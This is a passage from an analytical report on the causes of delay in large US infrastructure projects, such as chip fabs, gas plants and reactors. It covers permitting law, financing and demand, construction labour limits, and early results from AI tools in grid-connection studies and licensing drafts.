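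Joule Post calls the 150-day limit on filing lawsuits the sharpest change. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the bill, thinks it matters less, because people who followed a review have had plenty of time to decide whether to sue and usually file as quickly as they can. If so, the limit will prevent few lawsuits. Letting work continue while an agency corrects its review should save more time, because many lawsuits would no longer delay the project. Lenders may still hesitate to pay for a project while a court is considering its approval.

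Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so it is far too early to know whether projects will finish sooner. The law could help long power lines more than fabs because it expands federal authority to approve some interstate lines (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). State refusals have been a major obstacle to such lines.

An executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the December law also changes nuclear licensing. Faster licensing would let crews pour concrete sooner if the site, design and money were ready. But Vogtle 3 took 121 months from first concrete to grid connection, and faster licensing would have shortened little of that.

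Governments can also cause delay by refusing to process applications. In January 2025 President Trump froze federal permits for wind energy, and developers and states sued. Challenges to the administration's orders had largely succeeded by July 2026, according to Legal Planet's *Which way is the wind blowing in wind energy litigation?* (2026). The new law makes permits harder to revoke, partly in response to such actions.

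### What reviews prevent, and what delay costs

Fabs produce thousands of tons of hazardous waste a year and use PFAS, chemicals that take a very long time to break down in the environment. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the 2024 exemption removed the last federal means of assessing what a huge fab does to drinking water and air, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's in the new Building Chips in America Act* (2024). Exempt fabs still need state air and water permits, but these don't necessarily require anyone to consider all the effects together or compare other sites.

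A review can also improve a project. SunZia's final route avoided a missile range and satisfied bird conservation groups. Finding that route took far too long, but moving the towers after construction would have been worse.

Bookbinder, a critic of the December law, also argues that it permanently locks in the terms of a project's federal permits, even if circumstances change, and makes them almost impossible to enforce. Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns about the bill in November. C2ES Action (2026), which supports the law, accepted that they had asked hard questions, but expects it to lower electricity prices and cut carbon emissions by getting clean energy built.

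Delay is also expensive. CSIS cites an estimate of up to 5% of a large project's cost per year, or up to $1 billion a year for a $20 billion fab. White House economists calculate that completing every full statement within two years would eventually raise US output by $82–164 billion a year. That estimate comes from a model, and the administration that produced it was promoting the bill. The gain also depends on how many projects could start sooner, and many would still have to wait for transformers or a grid connection.

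### Which parts of permitting could automation shorten?

Permitting time consists of several kinds of waiting, and automation would affect them very differently:

| Kind of time | Example | What automation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | writing and checking a statement of about 1,700 pages | cut months to days or weeks, if officials trust the results |
| Legal waiting periods | public comment, or a minimum wait before a decision | nothing, unless lawmakers shorten them |
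| Seasonal limits | surveying migrating birds, or clearing trees when bats are absent | help crews finish within the season |
| Disputes | SunZia's route, or the freeze on wind permits | find compromises sooner, but not make people accept them |

The federal data can't be divided into these categories, but they do show that agencies typically took longer than the law required between the final statement and the decision. CEQ's old rules generally required a wait of at least 30 days, and the median gap was 2.8 months. Faster paperwork or quicker decisions might have shortened the extra time.

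Seasonal limits can turn a small delay into a large one. According to Particle.news' *Micron Sets Jan. 16 Groundbreaking for New York Megafab*, Micron had to clear hundreds of acres of trees in Clay by 31 March 2026, because rules protecting endangered bats forbid cutting from April to October. If Micron had missed that date by a week, it would have had to wait until November. In that case, software that got the permit approved a week earlier could have saved seven months.

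Automation could even lengthen disputes. AI tools that draft permit applications could help opponents find errors in them and write detailed objections, which would create more work for agencies that have to answer every serious objection. Agencies could use AI to write the answers, but officials would still have to decide whose interests to put first.

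## How do financing and uncertain demand lengthen schedules?

An owner who has every permit may still be waiting for customers or money, and some owners slow down after construction begins. Intel's first fab in Ohio is due to open at least five years late. Crews have worked on it continuously since 2022, but Intel chose to build slowly because it didn't have enough customers for the chips.

### What an owner settles before committing the money

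A developer planning a gas plant needs a site, permits, a builder's price and a delivery date for the turbine before it makes the final investment decision. It also needs a customer willing to sign a contract for the power, often for 15 years or more. A bank lends against that contract after checking that the payments would cover the debt even if the plant opened late. If the plan relies on a subsidy, the developer may wait for that too.

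These agreements depend on each other. The customer wants to know when the plant will open, which depends on when the turbine arrives. The turbine maker wants a deposit, but the developer may not have the money until the customer signs. A rich developer can pay the deposit itself and risk losing it.

TSMC is profitable enough to build fabs without bank loans. Its operations brought in NT$2.3 trillion (Taiwan dollars) of cash in 2025, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion on buildings and equipment. But it still has to know who will buy the chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers need two or three years to design a product for an advanced process. TSMC therefore starts working with them at least that far ahead, and often has to commit to a fab before customers have designed the chips it will make. It had already begun building its second fab in Kumamoto when it said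 that the choice of process there would depend on customers.

Newcomers to contract chipmaking have a harder time because customers want to see a process working before they order, while the chipmaker wants orders before it pays to get the process working. In *Steps in the Right Direction*, Tan (2025) told Intel's staff that spending on its next process, 14A, would depend on confirmed customer commitments. A year later, Intel committed to high-volume production on 14A in 2028, according to Tan and Zinsner (2026) in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*. They cited progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own chips, a source of demand TSMC doesn't have because it sells no chips of its own.

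### Intel in Ohio

Intel announced its Ohio fabs in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later, with the first due to open in 2025, according to Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion dollar Ohio semiconductor plant* (2025). TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) reported that the opening date had slipped to the end of 2026 by February 2024, and ENR reports a further delay to 2027.

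The longest delay came in February 2025, when Intel moved the opening of its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032 (*Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, 2025). The company said it would build more slowly to match demand, but could speed up if customers wanted more. Fortune also mentions financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive.

Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's CEO in March 2025, slowed the work again that July, writing that Intel had invested "too much, too soon – without adequate demand". Weak demand also led him to cancel projects in Germany and Poland that Intel had already paused for about two years. The German fab was to cost €40 billion, with subsidies covering €10 billion, according to The Stack's *New Intel CEO kills off 50 billion in global projects*.

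If Intel had built its first Ohio fab as fast as the average American fab of the 2010s, the fab would have opened in spring 2025. At the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab, it would have started high-volume production in early 2026. Intel now plans to start about five years after that, and attributes the delay to demand, not construction problems. But databases will eventually list the project as an American fab that took eight or nine years to build, and someone who sees only the average for American fabs might blame permits or builders.

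Intel had spent more than $5 billion of the planned $28 billion by the end of 2025, including $1.4 billion that year, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026). At that rate, spending the rest would take about 16 years, but spending will have to rise sharply once Intel buys the production machines, which make up most of a fab's cost. A county commissioner said that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered them and they would take about two years to arrive, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). If the fab then takes another two years to start production, as TSMC's did, Intel would have to order its first machines between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 to open between the end of 2030 and the end of 2031.

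The slowdown has affected other companies too. The mayor of New Albany told WYSU that some suppliers planning to work with Intel were also waiting to start operating.

Demand has since recovered. By July 2026 Intel couldn't make enough chips, and Tan and Zinsner raised planned capital spending for the year to more than $20 billion. They said the company was ordering machines aggressively and finishing cleanrooms sooner. But the Ohio schedule had not changed by October, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026).

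Intel had a faster option in Arizona, where it had already finished the shell of another fab. It began installing machines there in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. An owner unsure of demand can deliberately pay for a shell early and leave it empty until customers appear. The memory maker SK Hynix has discussed leasing space at Intel's Ohio site, according to Reuters reporting in TechSpot's *SK Hynix eyes Intel's Ohio fabs for US memory production* (2026).

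With hindsight, a fab that opened in early 2026 would have been very useful to Intel. But in July 2025 the company was cutting about 15% of its workforce and had not yet launched the first product made on its newest process.

### Samsung in Texas

The planned opening of Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, also slipped from 2024 to 2025. TrendForce attributed this to a lack of US subsidies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the government finalised a grant of about $4.7 billion in December 2024 and the fab still didn't open in 2025.

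A large order from Tesla led Samsung to sharply accelerate construction of its Texas fab, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), a Russian news report. In September 2026, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that production had started early. A later report, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026), puts mass production in 2027, so any earlier output was probably test wafers.

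The Tesla contract is worth $16.5 billion and runs through 2033, while Samsung's investment exceeds $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). Spread over 2027 to 2033, the contract would bring in about $2.4 billion a year. Samsung has to pay for staff, power and materials out of that, so the contract won't repay the cost of the fab on its own. But it made finishing the fab more attractive than leaving it idle.

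### How time raises cost

An owner pays for a plant long before the plant earns anything, so interest builds up during construction. Suppose the owner spends a sum C evenly over T years at a yearly interest rate i. Money spent on the first day gathers interest for all T years, and money spent on the last day gathers none. Adding up the whole period, with continuous compounding, gives:

cost at completion = C × (e^(iT) − 1) ÷ (iT)

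| Construction time | Added at 4% | Added at 8% | Added at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| 5 years | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| 10 years | 23% | 53% | 93% |

The result depends only on the interest rate multiplied by the construction time, so doubling either has the same effect. Ten years at 4% and five years at 8% both add 23%.

Slow projects often face high interest rates too. Lenders know that reactors and dams tend to finish late, so they may charge a higher rate. A plant with $10 billion of construction costs, built in five years at 8%, costs $12.3 billion by the time it opens, and the interest is then about $1 billion a year. If the same plant takes ten years at 12%, it costs $19.3 billion, and the interest is $2.3 billion a year. Customers would have to pay more than twice as much just to cover the interest.

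Few customers will sign such a contract, so the owner looks for a subsidy or a cheaper loan. Meanwhile, builders' quotes expire and engineers take other jobs. Restarting then costs more and takes longer, which makes the project harder to finance. A solar farm built in two years largely avoids this problem.

Spending is rarely even over a project's life, so an owner can slow down fairly cheaply before the expensive machines arrive. At 8%, the $5 billion that Intel had spent in Ohio by the end of 2025 would accrue about $2.5 billion of interest by the end of 2030. If Intel had finished the $28 billion campus and found no customers, it would have lost $2.3 billion in interest in the first year alone.

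### Why suppliers with full order books expand cautiously

Companies that make turbines, transformers and chips for other people's projects have the same worry, because a new factory takes years to repay its cost and the boom may end before then.

Suppose a turbine maker can spend $1 billion on a new factory that takes three years to build, or the same amount on machines for existing buildings, which takes one year. Either investment earns $200 million a year while the boom lasts and $50 million a year afterwards. Ignoring interest, this is what the company gets back within ten years:

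| Investment of $1 billion | Boom lasts 5 years | Boom lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| New factory, ready after 3 years | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Machines in existing buildings, ready after 1 year | $1.05 billion | $1.8 billion |

The new factory breaks even on average only if the longer boom has at least a 47% chance of happening, but the extra machines recover their cost either way. GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding machines. If factories took one year to build instead of three, suppliers would have less reason to hold back, so faster construction could lead to more factories as well as earlier openings.

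Turbine makers have seen a boom end badly. In November 2017, Siemens said that worldwide demand for large gas turbines had fallen to about 110 a year, while manufacturers could make around 400. GE, which then owned the turbine business that is now part of GE Vernova, had bought the power business of its French rival Alstom only two years earlier. In December 2017, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division, and in 2018 it wrote off about $22 billion, mostly from the value of power businesses it had acquired.

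Data centres account for enough of today's demand that something similar could happen again. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70–80 GW is a "base market" that doesn't depend on AI, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). If manufacturers expanded to meet the full forecast and demand then fell to the base market, about a third of their capacity would be idle. Siemens Energy says it sees no sign of a slowdown.

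Chipmakers have more money at stake. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether AI was a bubble, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was also "very nervous". TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, more than 40% of its 2025 revenue, and he said that investing it carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. He asked the cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, checked their finances and concluded that they were richer than TSMC. When he asked whether they would have enough electricity to run the chips, they said they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

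Wei was satisfied enough to raise spending by at least 27% from its 2025 level of $40.9 billion. But he said he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

### Who takes the risk?

A customer can make a supplier less cautious by taking on some of the risk. A slot reservation transfers only a little of that risk, because if the customer drops out, the supplier may keep the payment but loses the sale. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy tries to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. That is much too soon to tell whether demand will last for the life of a factory.

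A non-refundable prepayment gives the supplier more protection. In the example above, a $350 million contribution from a customer towards the new factory would raise the return in the shorter boom to $1 billion. The turbine maker could then build without expecting to lose money, and the customer would bear the loss if the boom ended early.

With a purchase guarantee, the customer promises to buy a certain amount for several years, or to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. The guarantee protects the supplier only if the customer can pay, which is one reason Wei checked customers' finances. The supplier still bears the risk of building late or making something that doesn't work. Intel now adds capacity only when it has both volume commitments and evidence of progress, according to The Stack.

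Governments can also take on risk. The US government guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for the Vogtle reactors, which let the owners borrow more cheaply, but the reactors still finished seven years late.

### Has AI companies' money shortened the waits?

Demand from some buyers has shortened schedules. Tesla's order sped up Samsung's Taylor fab, and demand from American AI customers led TSMC to bring forward production at its second Arizona fab.

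Money has mostly changed which turbine buyers get served first. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy told investors customers are paying extra for faster delivery, and that prices are particularly high for data centre projects. But unless the factory makes more turbines, paying extra only pushes other buyers back. At GE Vernova, the estimated wait for a new customer roughly doubled in the year to June 2026, despite the money coming in.

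AI companies are only one cause of the shortage. Siemens Energy's base market alone is more than twice the average yearly demand of the decade before the pandemic, so manufacturers would probably have struggled to keep up even without the data centres.

Chip prices have risen too. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, listed price increases among the reasons for the company's higher profit margin in the second quarter of 2026. Higher profits give chipmakers the money and a reason to expand, and Intel expects to spend significantly more on capacity in 2027 than in 2026. Most of the extra supply is still to come, since Intel's new Arizona fab won't reach mass production until late 2028 and GE Vernova doesn't plan to reach full turbine output until 2030.

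## How short could the physical work be?

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, estimates that a new fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. If the owner already had the permits, money, workers and machines, it could probably take less than two years. The shortest possible time, or physical minimum, depends on how quickly materials set or dry, which jobs have to wait for others, how many people can work on a site at once, and how long testing takes.

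### Waiting for materials

Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, and ordinary mixes reach more than half of that within a week. Crews can build on it before 28 days because the lower part of a building carries little weight at first. A faster-setting mix shortens the wait, and steel columns or factory-cast concrete parts avoid most of it. The delay on site therefore depends largely on the design, though the reaction always takes some time. Thick blocks, such as dams and the foundations under gas turbines, are harder to speed up because the heat of setting can crack them.

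Large steel forgings, such as turbine rotors, can crack from the inside if they contain too much hydrogen. A forge can remove the hydrogen by keeping the solid steel at about 650°C while the gas escapes. Doubling the diameter roughly quadruples the time this takes, and ABB's *Hydrogen control of large bottom-poured forging ingots at Ellwood Quality Steels* calls the wait for large forgings "prohibitively long". Manufacturers can't change how fast hydrogen moves through solid steel, but they can avoid the wait by removing most of the hydrogen while the steel is still liquid. Ellwood, an American steelmaker that casts ingots of up to 170 tonnes, does this.

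Transformer makers have to dry the paper insulation around the windings. *Vapor phase transformer drying* (Steeves) describes a typical cycle, in which hot solvent sprayed onto the windings heats them for 105 hours and a stronger vacuum then draws out the remaining water. Bigger windings take longer. *Cut and dry* (Rindlisbacher and von Ah, 2005) reports that heating a small transformer from the inside with an electric current takes at most half as long as using hot air. For large transformers already on site, a similar method removed 20 litres of water a day, compared with 2.5 litres for the usual one. Rindlisbacher and von Ah worked for a company that sells this equipment, but the difference is large enough to suggest that current drying times are well above the minimum.

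Even the slower factory process takes days, while buyers wait 18 to 48 months for a large transformer. Drying and forging also happen before the equipment reaches the site, so they don't add to the physical minimum unless something goes wrong. For example, a transformer that gets damp on site can take several weeks to dry by the usual method.

### Waiting for other crews

Builders have to lay foundations before they put up the frame, and put up the frame before they add the roof. In a fab, they also need clean air before they can install the tools. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaking startup, completed these steps quickly. It broke ground in September 2023, received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine 15 months later and first used it on 1 April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. TSMC took 20 months to start moving tools into its first Arizona fab.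 At a plant Exyte built for Siltronic, which makes blank silicon wafers, the two main buildings were ready for equipment after 18 and 22 months.

The minimum time from groundbreaking to tool move-in is therefore at most 15 months. Builders can move tools in sooner by finishing one bay at a time, but every bay needs power, water and gases from shared systems. Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real* describes a fab as a machine that must work as a whole from the first day.

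Present fab designs require crews to finish the cleanroom before they install the tools. Fabs already move wafers in sealed containers. If each tool also had its own clean enclosure, crews might be able to install it while others were still finishing the hall. Designers would still have to protect the tools from vibration and dust during installation.

### How many people can build a fab at once?

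Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, Semiconductor Digest reports. A large site can have around 10,000 workers a day, according to SEMI. If 10,000 people worked 50 hours a week, 35 million hours would take 70 weeks:

weeks = total work-hours ÷ (workers × hours per week) = 35,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 50) = 70

With 10,000 workers, 30 to 40 million hours of work would take 60 to 80 weeks. But 10,000 is probably closer to the peak than the average, because a site needs fewer people at the beginning and end. If the peak were 1.6 times the average, there would be 6,250 workers on average, and the midpoint of the range would take 112 weeks. That is about 26 months, close to the 24 months Exyte allows for construction in the United States.

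Twenty thousand people could finish in 35 weeks only if they could divide the work without getting in each other's way. Evoy's *Identifying worker density constraints during process outages* found that construction studies typically estimate that crowding reduces productivity by about 20%, with some estimates as high as 50%. One set of figures suggests that electricians lose no productivity when each has 17.7 square metres, but lose half of it when each has only 8.4.

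By those figures, a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom has room for about 2,260 electricians working at full speed. Putting 4,760 in the same space would more than double the wage bill but get only about 5% more work done. A fab has other floors where people can work, and estimates of the space each person needs range from 2 to 25 square metres, but at some point adding people to a room must stop helping.

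*Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity* (Hanna, 2004) explains some of the reasons. People block each other, supervisors have more workers to look after, and tools and materials run short. New workers also take two or three weeks to become fully productive. In one example, a sheet-metal contractor had 15 workers at the peak but 6.7 on average, and Hanna used a model to estimate that the crowding reduced their output by 15%.

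Ottesen (2019), in *CPM Schedule Density*, found a strong correlation between overlapping work and labour productivity in five projects, including piping at a power plant, but five projects are too few to give a general rule. The space each worker occupies is a physical limit, but better planning could prevent much of the waiting for tools, instructions and supervisors.

### Longer hours or a second shift?

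Overtime helps at first. Business Roundtable's *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980) estimated how much a person gets done, measured in hours of normal work:

| Weeks of overtime so far | Output from a 50-hour week | Output from a 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
| 4–6 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| 6–8 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| 8–10 | 37.6 | 39.6 |

After eight weeks of working 50 or 60 hours a week, people get slightly less done each week than they would working 40. On this evidence, 10,000 people would take 92 weeks to build the fab if they worked 50 hours a week, and 88 weeks if they worked 40.

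The Business Roundtable represents the heads of large companies, which pay for construction and have a reason to discourage overtime. *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* (1997) later found smaller productivity losses, of 10–15% for 50- and 60-hour weeks, in 121 weeks of data from four industrial projects. It nevertheless described the older estimates as reasonable. With a 10–15% loss, crews working 50-hour weeks would finish the fab in 78 to 82 weeks, saving between five and ten weeks.

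The 1997 study attributes the loss to managers' failure to supply materials, tools, equipment and information fast enough for the longer week. If so, better logistics could recover much of it. Fatigue is harder to avoid. The Business Roundtable reports that on a project running 70 hours a week, closing the site for one Sunday raised the crew's weekly performance from 86% of the standard to 99%.

A second shift avoids both very long hours and some of the crowding. Hanna estimates a loss of 8% on a project where the second shift worked about a fifth of the budgeted hours. The cost comes from poor handovers, tired night workers and managers who are not there at night. Running a full second shift for the whole project would probably lose more. The estimates for a fab needing 35 million hours compare as follows:

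| Workforce | Output lost | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 40 hours a week | none | 88 |
| 10,000 people, 50 hours a week | 10–15% | 78–82 |
| 10,000 people, 50 hours a week | up to 25% (Business Roundtable) | 92 |
| 20,000 people at the same time, 50 hours a week | 20% from crowding | 44 |
| 20,000 people at the same time, 50 hours a week | 50% from crowding | 70 |
| 20,000 people in two shifts, 40 hours a week | 8% | 48 |

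The rows for 20,000 people working at the same time leave out any loss from overtime, so two shifts are probably the better choice. Builders would also need to find twice as many skilled workers. SEMI already describes skilled labour as the industry's biggest constraint, with electricians in particular demand.

### What does each extra month cost?

Crowding is one reason that extra spending shortens a schedule by less and less. Suppose a job needs 1,000 worker-months. A crew of 100 finishes in ten months. A crew of 200 that loses 20% of its output to crowding takes 6.25 months and uses 1,250 worker-months. A crew of 400 that loses half its output takes five months and uses 2,000. The first doubling requires about 67 extra worker-months for each month it saves, and the second requires 600.

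The critical path also makes each further cut in construction time more expensive. An owner who wants to finish sooner starts with whichever task on that path is cheapest to speed up. Once that task is as short as it can be, the next one costs more. As the path gets shorter, other chains of tasks also become critical, so the owner has to pay to shorten several at once.

Most projects may be far from the point where going faster becomes this expensive. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects and estimated that finishing a month sooner would have cut the average project's cost by $6.3 million. Speeding up would have raised costs for only 12% of them. A shorter project needs fewer months of management, equipment hire and site services, which may save more than a moderately larger crew costs. But the estimates are for small changes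 to ordinary schedules, so they can't show what it would cost to build a fab in half the usual time.

### Moving the work off-site

Building modules in factories while crews prepare the site also reduces crowding there. If a third of the 35 million hours of labor moved to factories, the site work would take two shifts of 10,000 workers 32 weeks instead of 48.

In an extreme case, crews launched the Liberty ship Robert E. Peary within five days of laying its keel by using prefabricated sections. A typical Liberty ship took about 30 days from keel-laying to delivery. Because delivery comes after launch, the saving was less than 25 days, and that doesn't count the time spent building the sections beforehand.

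Modules can also cause delays, as they did at the Vogtle nuclear plant, where early ones needed rework. A mistake in a module is harder to fix than one in a loose pipe, because the parts around it may already be in place. Off-site work therefore suits a finished design better than one engineers are still changing.

Using smaller units, such as battery containers or small gas turbines, removes some limits. A small transformer, for example, dries faster than a large one.

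### How fast can a fab learn?

A wafer for a 2-nanometre process typically spends about 120 days in production. Six rounds of changes, each depending on the result of the last, would take about two years. Engineers avoid much of this delay by running experiments in parallel and testing partly finished wafers.

Most of the 120 days is probably waiting. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling fab cycle times* identifies queues between steps as the biggest part of production time. A fab with 12,000 batches in progress that starts 4,000 a month takes three months to finish each one. Starting fewer wafers shortens the queues, and a batch in a nearly empty fab takes little longer than its processing time. The owner may accept idle tools while production is ramping up, because early wafers are worth more for what engineers learn from them than for the chips on them. Idle tools cost far more once the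 fab is in full production.

Batches add more waiting. A lithography machine might take a minute per wafer, but the first wafer in a batch of 25 can't move on until the last is done. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually. It promises to cut the usual 120 days to 50, or to 15 for urgent orders, according to van Gerven (2025), *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Six consecutive rounds would then take ten months, or three months for urgent orders.

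Rapidus produced working transistors 12 days after its first batch entered the line, Converge Digest (2025) reports. These were probably not finished chips, because transistors are made before most of the wiring. The company hasn't published a yield. Processing wafers individually also means that some tools handle fewer wafers an hour and the equipment costs more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

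The rest of the industry has been getting slower. SEMI's *From latency to reaction* calculates that production times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles them in five years. It attributes the increase to more complex processes and stricter quality control. Rapidus's target suggests that the minimum time for the processing steps is no more than about two weeks.

How long it takes to raise yield also depends on how new the process is. EmbeddedRelated quotes a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of about 24 weeks. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives three to six months for older processes and about a year for advanced ones. Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months, but it still plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, at least 30 months after it first used its lithography machine. Rapidus is learning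 a process that came from IBM, and it had no committed high-volume customer when Tom's Hardware reviewed its plans, so its schedule is much longer than the physical minimum.

### An estimate for a fab and a gas plant

The following estimate is for a large fab that uses a proven process, with experienced crews working two shifts and every machine ready when they need it:

| Stage | Estimated months |
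|---|---|
| Foundations, shell and first cleanroom | 5–8 |
| Installing and testing the first full set of tools | 3–4 |
| Getting the first wafers through the line | 1–2 |
| Raising yield while crews install the remaining tools | 3–6 |
| Total to full output | 12–20 |

The fab would start its first wafers after 8 to 12 months. Exyte's 13 months for construction in Taiwan is just above that range, so the upper end needs only a modest improvement on current practice. The lower end requires factories to do about a third of the work, and nobody has built a large fab that way. If the process were new and raising the yield took a year, the total would be 21 to 26 months.

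The physical minimum for a simple-cycle gas plant is probably five to nine months. Newkirk and colleagues' formula gives about 12 months of work after the turbine arrives, and the foundations might take two or three months before that. Adding a second shift, with an 8% loss of productivity, would cut the 12 months to six and a half. The lower end of the range assumes the turbine comes in large, tested modules. xAI's trailer-mounted generators were running within about four months, but a permanent plant needs more substantial foundations and connections.

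A combined-cycle plant would probably take 9 to 15 months. The same calculation gives a little over nine months, but crews also have to weld, clean and pressure-test the steam pipes, and they can't test the steam turbine properly until the gas turbines produce enough heat.

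## What have AI and robots done so far to shorten construction?

AI and other software have cut some of the paperwork and calculation behind large projects from weeks, or even years, to days. At one solar farm in California, robots have nearly doubled the number of panels each worker installs. There is little evidence yet that a power plant, fab or transmission line has opened sooner as a result, partly because most of these trials are recent.

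### Grid connection studies

The largest measured saving is at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. MISO studies new power plants in batches, and each study has three phases. In the first phase, MISO estimates which lines a batch would overload and what the upgrades would cost. Engineers used to assemble much of the computer model by hand, run it, choose upgrades, add them to the model and repeat until no overloads remained. Software called SUGAR now does most of this work. It follows published rules for choosing upgrades, so it is closer to ordinary automation than to a chatbot.

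In a trial, SUGAR took 10 days to repeat a study that had taken nearly two years, and got largely similar results, according to *Commissioner Rosner’s Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*. It matched more than 99% of the constraints that MISO's existing software had found, a MISO manager reported in Westphal (2025), *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*.

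In real use, the first phase of MISO's interconnection study took about 90 days for the 2023 batch, compared with more than two years for earlier batches, according to *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026), which was written for a clean energy trade group. The software may not explain the whole improvement. The 2023 batch had 351 requests, fewer than half as many as the previous one. About half of the original applicants had dropped out before the study began, which MISO attributes to a new withdrawal penalty.

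MISO's process is supposed to take 373 days, with only about 100 for the first phase, but in practice it has taken three to four years. In April 2025 MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the later phases, according to an ESIG question-and-answer document (2025). MISO repeatedly postponed its schedules in the first half of 2026. Developers worry that engineers will have to correct the automated cost estimates later, which would use up some of the time saved.

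Plants can also wait a long time after the studies end. In autumn 2025, MISO had 59.2 GW of capacity that had signed connection agreements but wasn't yet operating, and by March 2026 it had 75.6 GW. MISO attributes about 40% of these delays to the companies that own the transmission lines, 18% to regulators, 11% to problems with power purchase contracts and 8% to supply chains. Faster studies would let plants sign agreements sooner but wouldn't remove these later delays.

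PJM is testing HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project that checks applications to connect to its grid for errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says HyperQ reads applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a task that normally takes weeks. PJM still took 14 weeks after its April 2026 application deadline to announce that 715 of 811 projects had qualified, going by the dates in its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026).

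PJM plans to evaluate HyperQ during this round, which it expects to finish in 2028. Checking applications faster doesn't shorten the engineering studies that follow. PJM reported that in an earlier batch, the first two of the three system studies took an average of 120 and 183 days.

SPP (2025), the grid operator for 14 central states, announced in September 2025 that it had completed its plan to clear its backlog of grid-connection studies. Campbell and colleagues credit both a more efficient process and automation for this, but they found no strong evidence yet that connections had become faster nationwide.

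### Reactor licences

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool from the startup Everstar had converted a reactor's safety analysis into part of a licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, while a team typically takes four to six weeks to do the same work. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was a single chapter, and an expert reviewer judged that it met the standard expected of a first draft, or "Revision 0".

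*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from a Microsoft tool at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed one chapter and estimated that starting from the AI's draft would save about half the usual writing time. But the draft included emergency cooling and boric acid systems that weren't part of the design, and it gave a heat output of 600 MW for a reactor in a test facility that can handle only 20 MW. It also still contained some of the AI agents' remarks to each other.

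Many of these faults came from the model, GPT-4o. It was already far behind the best models, but the laboratory's secure government cloud offered nothing newer. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so this test is a poor guide to what AI could do now.

Neither test could make a plant open sooner, because both used a hypothetical reactor. Even on a real project, drafting is only part of the wait. At Saeul 3 in South Korea, more than five years passed between the application for an operating licence and the approval. The Department of Energy also cites a study projecting that AI could cut regulators' review cycles by as much as half.

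### Design, scheduling and virtual commissioning

Most of the available figures for engineering design are targets. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia aim to halve reactor development time by using AI in everything from design to operation, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026).

The effect of scheduling tools is hard to separate from other changes. PJM kept to its timetable for clearing old applications after it introduced project management software, but it also hired more staff. The timetable was for studies, so PJM's experience provides little evidence about whether such software would speed up work on a building site.

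Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* presents virtual commissioning as an answer to slow American construction. Engineers build a detailed digital model of a plant and test it before construction begins. They might simulate a pump failure and discover that the remaining pumps can't keep the machines cool. They could then fix the problem by changing a drawing instead of ripping out pipes in a finished fab. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz described the method as a way to "basically commission the fab without the fab being built", Semiconductor Digest reported, but he gave no figure for the months saved.

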